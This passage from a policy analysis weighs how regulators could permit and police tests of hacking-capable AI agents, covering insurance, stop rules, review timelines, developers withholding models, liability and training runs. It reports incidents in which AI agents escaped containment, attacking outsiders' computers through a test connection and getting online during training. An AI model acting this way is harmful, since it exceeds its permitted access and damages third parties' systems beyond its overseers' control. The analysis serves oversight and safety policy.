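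Insurance is hard to price for the same reason. If each affected run cost an outsider $100,000, the expected total for 10,000 runs would be $43,000 at Anthropic's rate and $82 million at AISI's. AISI's agents had open access, so the higher figure is far too pessimistic for this test, but an insurer would have little evidence for choosing a figure in between. The regulator could instead require a fixed amount of coverage, such as $10 million, which would compensate a hundred victims at $100,000 each. An insurer with $10 million at stake would also have a reason to inspect the gateway.

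The stop rule has to apply to every run because one flaw in the gateway may affect them all. If staff took 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was real, 1,670 agents would do a combined 835 hours of work in that time.

The contractor, not just the developer, would have to report incidents, because the contractor holds the gateway's logs. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the US government's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. That requirement may not cover contractors.

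If the contractor accepts all this, the reviewer can approve the test for one model, one scenario and one network set-up. The approval should expire after a few weeks, even if nothing has gone wrong, because new websites appear and earlier checks go out of date.

### Time, and the burden on outside evaluators

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If a regulator took two weeks to read an application, the test results would come too late to help decide whether to release a model.

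But most of the application doesn't depend on the model, so a contractor could get its gateway, scenario, staff and insurance approved months in advance. When the model arrived, the contractor would test the connection, let the model attack the copy of the gateway and send the results to a reviewer, who would have to answer within a day. This would take much of a 72-hour schedule, so the developer would probably have to allow another day or two.

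The deadline is also partly the developer's choice, because it comes from the planned release date. Skipping the review can lose more time than it saves. After its July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it took about eight weeks before it could resume most of its work.

A permit could hurt outside evaluators more than large developers, who can test a model at any time during its development. An outsider has to fit its work into the time the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders typically get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week's wait for approval would delay a developer's own test by a week, but might leave an outsider with no time to test.

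This is a serious objection to a badly designed permit. The regulator could answer it by starting the outside evaluator's allotted time only when it approves the test, and by making the developer share the paperwork and pay the fee. Developers may resist. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up a developer's staff time and can interfere with release schedules, but they also expect common standards to save time that developers and evaluators now spend negotiating terms. They point to AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. A standard application form could save time in the same way.

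Accreditation might help some smaller evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think a certificate would help British companies win private contracts as well as government work. But an inspection may cost a charity with five employees about as much as a contractor with hundreds. It would be better to subsidise inspections for small evaluators than to exempt them, because the danger to outsiders depends on the model and its internet connection, and a five-person charity may be testing the most capable model in the world.

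### Whether developers would withhold models or test abroad

AISI relies on developers' cooperation, so a developer that disliked British rules could stop sending it models. The institute temporarily lost early access in autumn 2026, but for a different reason.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". AISI had typically tested models before their release. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

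On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The interruption had lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. AISI could presumably have tested the public versions in the meantime, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and usage limits may prevent an evaluator from running enough tests.

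The dispute shows how easily AISI can lose access, even without a British permit. It is weak evidence that a permit would drive developers away, because the official's explanation concerned American priorities, not British rules or the July incident. The companies also complied with a request from their own government, which has far more influence over them than Britain does.

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned on the BBC in December that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.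 Reynolds seems to think they are, at least for testing, or that legislation would be worse.

His warning is about compulsory testing, but withholding is a greater problem for a permit. If a law required testing before sale, a developer that refused would lose its British customers. But a developer that needed a permit only for tests on British territory could test in another country and still sell in Britain. Britain would lose early knowledge of the model, and its residents would be no safer, because an agent tested abroad can still break into British computers over the internet.

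The permit would therefore have to apply to any developer that sells its models in the country, wherever it tests them, much as Australia plans to do with its safety duties. The regulator could require the gateway logs from a foreign test as a condition of sale. Britain would then face the risk Reynolds describes, that a developer would give up the British market rather than hand over the logs. A permit in the United States would mostly avoid this problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there.

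An international agreement would also help. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Even if governments agreed to one then, it would take time to come into force. Developers and contractors could put the same conditions into their contracts now, and those would apply in any country.

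### A shield from liability

If a company's agent broke into a hospital's network, the company could argue that the regulator had permitted the test. The regulator might support the company to avoid admitting that it had approved something dangerous.

Legislators could reduce this danger by stating that a permit is no defence to a victim's claim. In US negligence law, following a regulation usually counts as evidence of care but isn't conclusive. A victim could also use the permit application to show which risks the company knew about, and the gateway's logs to show whether it had kept to the conditions. LASST and California have had to base their cases against OpenAI partly on what the company chose to disclose.

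The no-fault cover in the worked application would protect victims even better. But it would leave out losses that are hard to price, such as the exposure of personal data, so victims would still need the right to sue.

### Whether regulators know enough

Reviewers with little technical knowledge could do many of the checks, such as reading a log of failed connections, calling the person on duty and confirming that the insurance covers intrusions by AI agents. But judging what an agent could do if it took control of a package service requires an expert, and developers and contractors can usually pay experts more than a government can.

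Expertise would not have been enough in any case. On 7 July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used advanced models to search its research platform for configuration errors. Eighteen days later, its agents began attacking outsiders through a connection that AISI had set up on purpose. A search for errors could not have revealed the problem, because the connection was working as intended. Someone needed to ask whether it should exist, which a reviewer with no stake in the result is more likely to do.

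In Britain, AISI has the most relevant staff for reviewing other organisations' tests, but it should not review its own. The National Cyber Security Centre could review those, having already helped AISI strengthen its controls after July. Ministers could arrange this without a new law, and it would be a cheap way to find out how long a review takes and how often the reviewer finds something the evaluator missed.

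### Training runs

OpenAI's agents first got online in May, during training. AISI also warns in its October paper that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A permit that applied only to evaluations would not cover these cases, and a developer could avoid it by calling a dangerous test part of training.

The regulator could base the permit requirement on what the agent can do. Any agent that can run code, has reduced safeguards and works on hacking tasks would need approval, whether the company was training the model or measuring it. This would close the loophole but greatly increase the number of runs the regulator has to cover. A model may attempt an enormous number of short tasks in training, so nobody could review each one. Its abilities also change as it learns, so nobody could rely for long on a containment test from the first week.

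The regulator would have to approve the training environment instead, and require new tests of its containment as the model improved. This arrangement would be closer to ControlAI's licences than to a permit for a single test. It would also let an official delay a developer's most expensive work, so developers would probably fight it much harder.

A government could reasonably start with evaluations, where staff deliberately set the agent to attack something, if it added one rule about training. If an agent escaped during training, the developer would have to suspend every test on the same infrastructure until it had closed the escape route. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have run its July tests until it had closed the route its agents had found in May.
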